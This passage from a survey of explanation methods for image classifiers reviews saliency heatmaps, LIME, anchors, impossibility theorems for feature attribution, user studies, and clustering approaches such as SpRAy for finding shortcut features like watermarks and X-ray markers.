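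This is strong evidence that one heatmap gives people little idea of how the network would treat even altered versions of the same image. It is weaker evidence that students did better because they saw more explanations. The graphs listed the network's confidence for many partly hidden images, which is close to what the questions asked, and students could click on an answer to highlight the relevant parts of the graph. Scores fell significantly when Shitole and colleagues removed either the highlighting or the graph structure.

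### A heatmap shows where, but not what

To describe a class, a reader has to recognise that the same thing mattered in different images. Hinns and Martens point out that saliency maps mark influential pixels without indicating what those pixels represent. The viewer has to identify them as, for example, an ear or a watermark.

Heatmaps are difficult to combine by position when the same feature appears in different places. Suppose that every horse photograph has a watermark in one of its four corners, chosen at random, and that each heatmap gives the watermark an importance of 1 and the horse in the centre 0.5. Averaging many of these heatmaps gives each corner 0.25 and the centre 0.5. The horse seems twice as important as any corner, although the watermark mattered more in every image. Grouping similar heatmaps has the same weakness. Hinns and Martens expect clustering to split such a watermark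 into several clusters, one for each position.

LIME's superpixels do not correspond across images, so the seventh superpixel of one photograph has nothing to do with the seventh superpixel of another. In text, the word "not" is the same unit in every sentence, and in a table of loan applications "income" is always the same column. Rathore and Tadepalli give image regions names such as "head" and "wing", so that explanations of different birds can be compared and combined. These names come from people or a second system, not from the heatmap.

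### What the impossibility theorems prove

So far the explanations have been correct for their own image. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that some widely used methods can fail even there. They ask whether a user can infer from an explanation how the model's output changes when one feature of the input changes slightly. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

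- **Completeness:** the importance values add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output on a baseline, such as an all-black image.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's importance depends only on its own function.

SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, has both properties, and so does integrated gradients.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size normally meet this condition, but purely linear models do not.

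A model with a single feature illustrates the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider three models that all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

| Model | Between 0 and 0.5 | Between 0.5 and 1 | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Rises from 0 to 0.5 | Rises from 0.5 to 1 | Output rises |
| Second | Rises from 0 to 2 | Falls from 2 to 1 | Output falls |
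| Third | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 | No change |

Each model continues in the same direction beyond 1. Completeness forces the importance to be 1 − 0 = 1 in all three cases, so the value can't show whether raising the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is also true with many features. For any behaviour near the input and any importance value, some model has both.

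They state the result in terms of a test that uses only the explanation to decide between two possible behaviours. Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is present. In the worst case over all permitted models:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such test has a better guarantee than guessing.

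This result describes the worst case, and the problem may be milder in trained networks. Two other results suggest that it also occurs outside contrived models. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of the importance value was wrong at least a quarter of the time. In experiments with neural networks on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test.

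The theorem covers none of the three methods compared here. LIME's weights need not add up to a difference in the model's output, and RISE's values are averages. Class activation maps add up to the raw score, apart from the bias. But they divide it among cells of the last layer, where the score is a linear function of the activations, whereas the theorem concerns input features and needs a richer set of models.

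Bilodeau and colleagues tested LIME only by experiment. On tables of data it sometimes did much better than chance, but on three sets of small images it was near chance, like every other method in the test. The image result is weak evidence of how LIME performs as people use it on photographs, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature and added slight noise, whereas LIME normally hides whole superpixels. They mention RISE among the methods that often work better in practice but lack a theory of when they are reliable.

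They propose instead to query the model directly about the question of interest. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of cases in which the model is sensitive to those features, with no false alarms. This guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the model's output can change.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that methods that give each feature its own value cannot represent even some simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The rule that needs both A and B illustrates the problem, because each feature alone adds 0 but the two together add 1, and no pair of separate values can reproduce this. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes giving importance to groups of features instead.

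In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out more of the ways the model could label other inputs than the prediction alone does. Several common kinds of explanation are uninformative if the model may be arbitrarily complex. For example, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. They prove these results for tabular data and leave the consequences for images to future work.

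Günther and colleagues also extend the negative results to any finite number of explanations. This is consistent with the sampling calculation, in which 149 heatmaps were enough to find a rare watermark. A random sample supports an estimate of how often a feature appears in explanations of similar images, whereas the negative results concern what a user can deduce with certainty about untested inputs.

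### When one decision is what needs explaining

Defenders of instance-level methods can reply that the methods were never presented as explaining more than single decisions, so the mistake lies with readers who generalise from a heatmap. Chockler and colleagues, for example, present their explanations as applying to one image only. This defence is fair, but developers often look at a few heatmaps because they want to know whether the classifier is sound. Ribeiro and colleagues encouraged a careful version of this practice when they proposed showing users several representative explanations.

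A person affected by one decision may also have little use for an account of the class. The applicant with a low income was refused because of that income, and saying that the model generally weighs income and debt would be less precise. But the local explanation, though enough to predict the refusal, may not show everything the applicant would need to change to be approved. If their debt is also high, a higher income alone would not lead to approval.

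### Explanations that state their own scope

Some explanations show which other inputs they apply to, but Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) argue in *Anchors* that LIME's explanations have "unclear coverage". In their example, a model rates a sentence containing "not bad" as positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader might then wrongly expect "not" to count as positive in "not good" as well.

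An anchor is a rule that is almost sufficient for the prediction, such as "if the sentence contains *not* and *bad*, the model predicts positive". The rule's precision is the probability that an altered input keeps the original label if it satisfies the rule, and the examples in the paper require at least 0.95. Its coverage is the probability that an altered input satisfies the rule. The method searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough.

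Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used simulated users to measure how well explanations apply to new cases, across three tabular datasets and three types of model. When a simulated user applied each LIME explanation to every new case, 66% to 81% of the predictions were correct. With anchors, 93% to 100% were correct, but the average anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of the cases. One explanation may therefore be highly reliable and still not describe most of the model's behaviour.

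They then asked 26 students to predict a model's answers and allowed them to say "I don't know". The table shows how often the students made a prediction and how often those predictions were correct.

| Task and number of explanations seen | LIME: predicted | LIME: correct | Anchors: predicted | Anchors: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 89% | 68% | 43% | 100% |
| Income, two | 79% | 90% | 62% | 87% |
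| Re-arrest, one | 55% | 98% | 25% | 98% |
| Re-arrest, two | 63% | 73% | 45% | 96% |
| Questions about a first photograph, one | 72% | 58% | 32% | 93% |
| Questions about a second photograph, one | 54% | 76% | 27% | 99% |

Students made predictions in more cases with LIME and were often wrong, while with anchors they usually recognised when the explanation did not apply. However, LIME did about as well as anchors in the second and third rows.

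Anchors solve less of the problem for images. The method keeps some superpixels of a photograph and covers the rest with parts of another picture. In one example, the classifier still chose the label "beagle" when only a few parts of the dog remained and the rest of the picture showed an underwater scene. The anchor's coverage refers to altered copies of that photograph, not to other photographs of beagles. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations cannot be compared across images.

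Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures of how far explanations carry over to other inputs. Both start from an input $x$ with the explanation $e(x)$ and draw another input $x'$ at random from those that occur in practice:

$$\text{consistency} = P\left[ f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x) \right]$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P\left[ f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ also holds for } x' \right]$$

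Their example is a classifier that labels a landscape "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". Suppose ten images receive this explanation and nine of them are labelled "savannah". The consistency for a savannah image in this group is 0.9. Suppose another ten images contain a zebra but receive other explanations, and five are labelled "savannah". The sufficiency is then 0.7, because 14 of the 20 images containing a zebra are labelled "savannah". The explanation is fairly reliable for the images that receive it, but a zebra alone is a weaker sign of "savannah" than a reader might think.

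Both measures depend on the images the classifier will be given. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal recogniser could reasonably ignore marsupials if the recogniser is used in North America, but not in Australia.

They also prove that LIME does not have perfect consistency, because two inputs can receive the same weights but different labels. SHAP has it, because its values determine the model's output up to a constant. Perfect consistency is of limited value, however, because Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also applies to SHAP.

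Sufficiency is hard even to define for heatmaps. A reader can check whether a rule such as "contains a zebra" holds for any photograph, but not whether a heatmap of one photograph holds for another. Consistency is easier to define but hard to measure, because two photographs almost never receive exactly the same heatmap. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish a method with a consistency of 1 from one with a consistency of 0.5.

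One remedy for low consistency is to treat similar explanations as the same. For SHAP on census data, keeping only the signs of the five most important features raised the estimated consistency from 0.02 to 0.89, but on heart disease data it rose only from 0 to 0.39. To apply this remedy to heatmaps, someone would have to decide which heatmaps count as the same explanation, and that depends on what the highlighted regions show.

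## What have explained examples shown people about whole classifiers?

Explained examples have helped people find faults that were visible in the images and affected most of a classifier's decisions. They have helped much less with predicting a classifier's answers to new images, recognising its mistakes, or finding faults that nobody suspected. In the most convincing cases, people saw signs of a fault in heatmaps and confirmed it with other tests.

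### Snow behind wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether LIME would reveal the flaw. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

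The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They looked at ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

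| Students (out of 27) | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

At least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the snow named it after seeing the explanations, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, as 12 had on the first.

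This flaw was also unusually easy to find. It decided nearly every prediction, so almost any ten photographs would have revealed it. If a watermark decided the predictions for only 2% of images, 20 heatmaps would probably miss it. Unlike most classifiers, this one had only two classes and one dominant rule, so a correct explanation of a single photograph came close to describing the whole classifier correctly.

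### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues describe a flaw that came from ordinary data collection in a VGG-16 trained to distinguish doctors from nurses. The training images were the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hair, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

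The researchers then counted the men and women in the search results. Men appeared in 78% of the images of doctors and women in 93% of the images of nurses. They added female doctors and male nurses to the training data, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose to 90%. In the examples they show, the new maps highlighted a doctor's white coat and stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves.

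The heatmaps alone could not show that the network was using gender, because hairstyles, glasses and caps occupy the same part of the image. The count showed that gender and label were correlated in the training data, but not that the network had learned the correlation. It does explain why the problem did not show up on the validation images. A rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for about 85% of the search results.

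Retraining is the best evidence of the cause, because the main change to the data was the balance of men and women. The new photographs may also have differed in other ways, such as clothing or setting. The network also used features other than gender, since a rule based on gender alone would score only 50% on a fully balanced test set.

Sorting the errors by gender might have revealed the same problem without heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues also interpreted the maps themselves, so the case doesn't show whether other users would have drawn the right conclusion.

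### Telling a stronger network from a weaker one

In a separate study, Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 crowd workers to compare two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, by their explanations. VGG-16 performed better on PASCAL VOC photographs, with a mean average precision of 79.09 to AlexNet's 69.20. The workers saw only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so they could not judge the networks by their answers. They rated relative reliability from −2 to +2, where +1 meant VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable and +2 clearly more reliable.

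The mean rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the sharp outlines from guided backpropagation, and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. So the workers favoured the better network with both methods, and somewhat more strongly with Guided Grad-CAM.

It is less clear what the workers were judging. Guided backpropagation's pictures hardly change when a network's upper layers are randomized, yet they accounted for most of the effect. The workers may simply have preferred the network with the clearer pictures, which was also the more accurate one. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it can't show whether they did. The workers were also not asked what either network had learned.

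In another test, 43 workers saw explanations of photographs that contained two kinds of object and had to say which kind each explanation depicted. They were right in 61% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation, so they often misread individual explanations even with the better method.

### Predicting the answer to a new image

People who understand a classifier should be able to predict its output for images they have not seen. This is a stricter test than asking whether they trust the classifier, because each prediction is either right or wrong.

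In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 classifier, which detects 20 kinds of object, would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each prediction, participants saw 12 similar training photographs: six in which the network had correctly detected the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had detected an animal that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of these examples. Nobody saw a heatmap of the new photograph.

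Participants who saw heatmaps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's answers, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045), or about 8.5 photographs out of 14 instead of 7.7. Showing class scores made no significant difference, and neither scores nor heatmaps changed how confident participants felt.

Participants had the most trouble predicting mistakes. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections, 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of the animals it missed. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%, because Alqaraawi and colleagues had deliberately included many errors. The researchers interpret the breakdown by type of outcome cautiously because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photographs in which the network had correctly found no animal.

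The heatmaps did change what people noticed. When participants saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they thought the network used were things a heatmap could mark, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% without heatmaps. They also mentioned general properties such as colour less often, which is a disadvantage if the network's mistakes come from lighting or contrast, which have no particular location. People also can't predict how far the score will fall when the legs are hidden just from knowing that legs matter.

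### When heatmaps help and when they don't

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,150 crowd workers and three tasks. The first repeated the husky and wolf test with the control group that the original lacked. The second used leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet classifier often confuses.

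In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, depending on their group, a heatmap for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers to seven new images without heatmaps. A control group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and did not depend on the classifier. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so participants could not succeed just by recognising the animals.

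The table shows usefulness combined over the three rounds. Usefulness is participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of a group that saw no heatmaps, so a value of 1 means no benefit. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
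| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Pixel gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies and wolves. In the last round, participants who had seen its maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for those without heatmaps. This is stronger evidence than the original study provided, because separate groups saw the images with and without explanations, and the participants had to apply what they had learned. No method helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME or RISE.

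They also found that methods that scored as more faithful on the deletion test were not more useful and, if anything, tended to be less useful. A faithful map can evidently still leave people unable to work out the classifier's rule.

Colin and colleagues' explanation is that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is. Snow and grass look different, so viewers can work out the rule from a highlighted background. When a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, viewers still have to guess which property of the ears matters. Consistent with this explanation, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But they compared only three tasks, which also differed in the network and in how hard the images were to classify, so the similarity may not be the cause.

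The explanation fits the experiment by Shitole and colleagues. In it, Grad-CAM maps did not significantly help students predict how the network would respond to partly covered images, even though the students had seen a heatmap of the same photograph.

### Recognising wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked whether explanations help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies of four explanation methods, with 50 crowd workers in each study. For Grad-CAM, they used photographs from ImageNet and from a collection of 200 bird species, which most people can't identify. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the heatmaps.

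In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its heatmap and rated how confident they were that it was correct. In the other, they saw heatmaps for four possible classes and were asked to choose the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Grad-CAM task | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet: believed the prediction | 70.8% | 55.2% |
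| Birds: chose the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet: chose the correct class out of four | 51.2% | 30.0% |

Participants believed about two thirds of the wrong bird predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already expects. No group judged the predictions without heatmaps, so the study can't show how much the heatmaps contributed to this belief. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which gives unreliable answers. That objection applies less to the task of choosing between four classes.

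When the network was wrong about a bird, participants did little better than chance at finding the correct class, but they identified the network's answer 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps therefore contained some information about what the network had predicted, but not about whether it was right. This is not necessarily a fault in Grad-CAM, because a faithful map of a mistaken decision should show the evidence that led to it, and only someone who knows birds can see that the evidence is poor.

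### Spurious features that nobody has named

In the husky experiment, the fault was visible in half of the photographs. Developers often face a harder problem because they don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks that classified hand X-rays by bone age, knee X-rays by severity of arthritis, and dogs by breed.

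The researchers added one of three signals to all training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the network then assigned them to the class trained with that signal. They counted a network as relying on the signal if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

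They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network on images that contained the tag. The table shows how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that marks only the tag. Identical images score 1 on this standard measure of visual similarity, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | Hands: network uses tag | Hands: network ignores tag | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
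|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dogs, the scores were nearly the same in both cases. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound network relied on it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it, with scores between 0.13 and 0.35.

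Images without the tag give a developer even less evidence. Their heatmaps did differ between the two kinds of network, with similarities from 0.32 to 0.75, but no such map shows that a tag would change the network's answer. In practice, developers also don't have a sound copy of the network to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table shows median ratings from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

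| Explanation | No warning: normal network | No warning: flawed network | Warning: normal network | Warning: flawed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the flawed network without a warning, and only the TCAV group did with one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the signal is unknown. The medians suggest a slightly milder conclusion. Even without a warning, people shown SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people shown no explanations. The explanations may have made users more cautious, but not enough to reject the network.

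The study did not include class activation maps, LIME or RISE, so it is only indirect evidence about them. Its conclusion is also disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown spurious features, and argues that some explanations may reveal them.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend heatmaps for checking a suspicion that a classifier relies on a particular visible feature. The user picks images that contain the feature and generates heatmaps for the class it is thought to favour. The researchers' own results included false alarms, so a highlighted feature would still need a further test, such as removing it from the image.

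### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) gives an example of such further tests. Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so a network could use any difference between the sources to tell positive from negative. DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks on 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital.

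The researchers made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope. Others highlighted the markers labelling the left or right side of the body, or arrows added to the image. For one positive X-ray the brightest regions were the bottom corners, and for another the only highlighted region was the diaphragm. The researchers came to suspect specific shortcuts from these maps, but could not tell from them how much of the networks' accuracy came from shortcuts.

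They therefore ran several further tests:

- **Other hospitals.** On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better. The loss also remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.
- **Generated images.** A generative network learned to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. It changed the lungs, but often also the side markers and the edges of the image. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label.
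- **Swapped markers.** Exchanging the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the first and multiplied them by about a million for the second. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size.
- **Moved shoulders.** The heatmaps had often highlighted shoulders near the top edge of positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700.

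The swaps show that markers and shoulder position could change the networks' answers, but each reported effect comes from only one or two X-rays. The networks' loss of performance in other hospitals shows that the problem affected the whole class, but it doesn't show which features caused it. DeGrave and colleagues needed both kinds of evidence to conclude that most of the performance came from shortcuts.

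Testing a classifier at another hospital can also miss a shortcut if it works there. The researchers found that differences in how patients were positioned carried over between their two datasets. A network could use these differences at both hospitals and appear to have learned the signs of the disease. Heatmaps can give people reason to suspect such a shortcut when accuracy figures would not.

Heatmaps are less useful for finding shortcuts that have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined collections of COVID-19 X-rays using networks that were each designed to detect one kind of shortcut. In COVIDx, a widely available collection, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. Like the sepia tone that LIME could not explain, these properties belong to the whole image, so even someone who studied many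 maps carefully might not discover them.

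## How can explanations of single decisions be combined into an account of a class?

Researchers combine explanations by choosing a few representative ones, averaging them, grouping them, or naming the highlighted regions so that one table can cover many images. Each approach needs something that a single heatmap doesn't provide, such as aligned images or labelled parts. The result is a hypothesis about the class, and the best way to test it is to add the suspected feature to many images, or remove it, and count how many predictions change.

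### Choosing which explanations to show

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, short for "submodular pick", for people who have time to read only a few explanations. It starts with a matrix $W$ that has one row per document and one column per word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute LIME weight of word $j$ in document $i$. SP-LIME then computes the importance of each word and the coverage of a set $V$ of documents:

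$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\right] I_j$$

Coverage is the total importance of all words that appear in at least one chosen explanation. Suppose there are four documents and every weight is 0 or 1:

| Document | "Posting" | "Host" | "God" | "Bible" | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
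| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Importance $I_j$ | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | |

If the reader has time for two explanations, SP-LIME first picks document 1, which has the highest coverage. Documents 2 and 3 would then add no coverage, so it picks document 4, although that document has the lowest coverage by itself.

Finding the best set is too slow for large collections, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the document that raises coverage most. This greedy rule reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage, because a document never adds more coverage when more documents have already been chosen. Coverage is computed from the explanations alone, so the guarantee does not show whether they are faithful. A word also counts as covered if it has any weight, however small, in at least one chosen document.

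Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME on classifiers that separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The original classifier relied partly on words in message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. They trained a second classifier after removing many such words from the training data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
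|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowd workers compared explanations from both classifiers and said which would do better in the real world. Each setting had 100 workers, who saw at most six documents with six highlighted words each. Most chose the better classifier, which they would have rejected if they had gone by accuracy on the newsgroup data. More workers chose it when SP-LIME picked the documents than when the documents were picked at random.

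In another experiment, workers without machine learning expertise deleted words that they thought should not matter, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier after each round. The three rounds took each person about 11 minutes in total. Accuracy on the web pages rose more with documents chosen by SP-LIME than with random ones, though it rose with both. These workers knew enough about religion to see that "Posting" was irrelevant, but an unfamiliar medical feature would be harder to judge.

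Ribeiro and colleagues did not extend SP-LIME to images, because photographs do not share superpixels the way documents share words. They suggested comparing superpixels by properties such as colour histograms, but left this to future work. Other methods use features that can be compared across photographs, such as positions in the image, named parts or directions inside the network.

### Averaging heatmaps of aligned images

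Heatmaps can be averaged position by position when each position shows the same thing in every image. Ramis and colleagues did this for faces. They made LIME and RISE heatmaps for positive examples of each expression, located landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, and warped every heatmap so that the landmarks lined up. They then averaged the heatmaps for each combination of expression, network, dataset and explanation method, which gave 24 averages.

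The averages showed that for "sad", VGG19 relied mainly on the eyes and AlexNet on the mouth and nose. For "happy", both relied on the mouth.

The averaged heatmaps did not show whether the networks were right. On photographs of people without intellectual disabilities, AlexNet's accuracy was about 86% and VGG19's about 89%. On recordings of 12 people with intellectual disabilities, accuracy fell to about 46% and 19%, yet the averages highlighted much the same regions. Ramis and colleagues conclude that the two groups express emotions differently, but the heatmaps are also compatible with other causes, such as differences in filming or labelling.

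An average can also hide separate strategies. Suppose one network recognises "happy" by the mouth alone in 60% of faces and by the eyes alone in the other 40%. A second network uses both in every face, with importances of 0.6 for the mouth and 0.4 for the eyes. Averaged over all faces, the importances are the same for both networks.

| Network | Mouth | Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| First, in 60% of faces | 1 | 0 |
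| First, in 40% of faces | 0 | 1 |
| First, average | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second, in every face | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Two networks can have identical average explanations even if covering the eyes would leave 60% of the first network's decisions unchanged and could affect all of the second's. VGG19's average explanation for "angry" highlighted the mouth, eyes and forehead, and could have come from either kind of network.

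### Grouping similar heatmaps

Clustering keeps such strategies apart. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.) The method has five steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every image of a class. The paper uses LRP.
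2. Shrink all heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, the ones most similar to it. Set $w_{ij} = 1$ if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W$ contains the links and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the number of links of each heatmap. Use them to estimate the number of groups, then assign the heatmaps to groups.
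5. Look at examples from each group.

The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of groups with no links between them. If four heatmaps form two pairs, each joined by a link of weight 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of weight 0.1 then joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The large jump after the second value still indicates two groups. Users look for such a jump because real data seldom separate perfectly. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$.

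They applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC photographs. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises local patterns in the image and passes the summary to a linear model. The two performed almost equally well on "horse", with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%. For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps:

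- a horse with its rider
- a source tag in portrait-format photographs
- a source tag in landscape-format photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

The tag was the copyright watermark that appears in some of the horse photographs. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed it from one of them, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier's label changed to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's prediction.

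People had already found the tag by inspecting individual heatmaps, so this result shows that SpRAy can recover a known fault. The result for the neural network's "aeroplane" class is stronger, because SpRAy found a group of heatmaps that highlighted the top and bottom borders, a pattern that earlier manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed. The software had padded photographs into squares by repeating their edge pixels, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain sky.

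The same tag produced two groups because its position depended on the photograph's format, which illustrates the weakness that Hinns and Martens point out. A person still has to recognise that both groups show the same tag.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the approach to ImageNet, photographs of faces and images of skin lesions, and developed ways to make a model rely less on features found this way. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, report that SpRAy struggled with complex features and very uneven groups. They trained networks on datasets with 800 training images, where the smallest groups had eight. SpRAy can also cluster relevance values from deeper layers, which may separate features that overlap in the image, such as a texture and a colour cast.

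### Separating shortcuts from useful evidence

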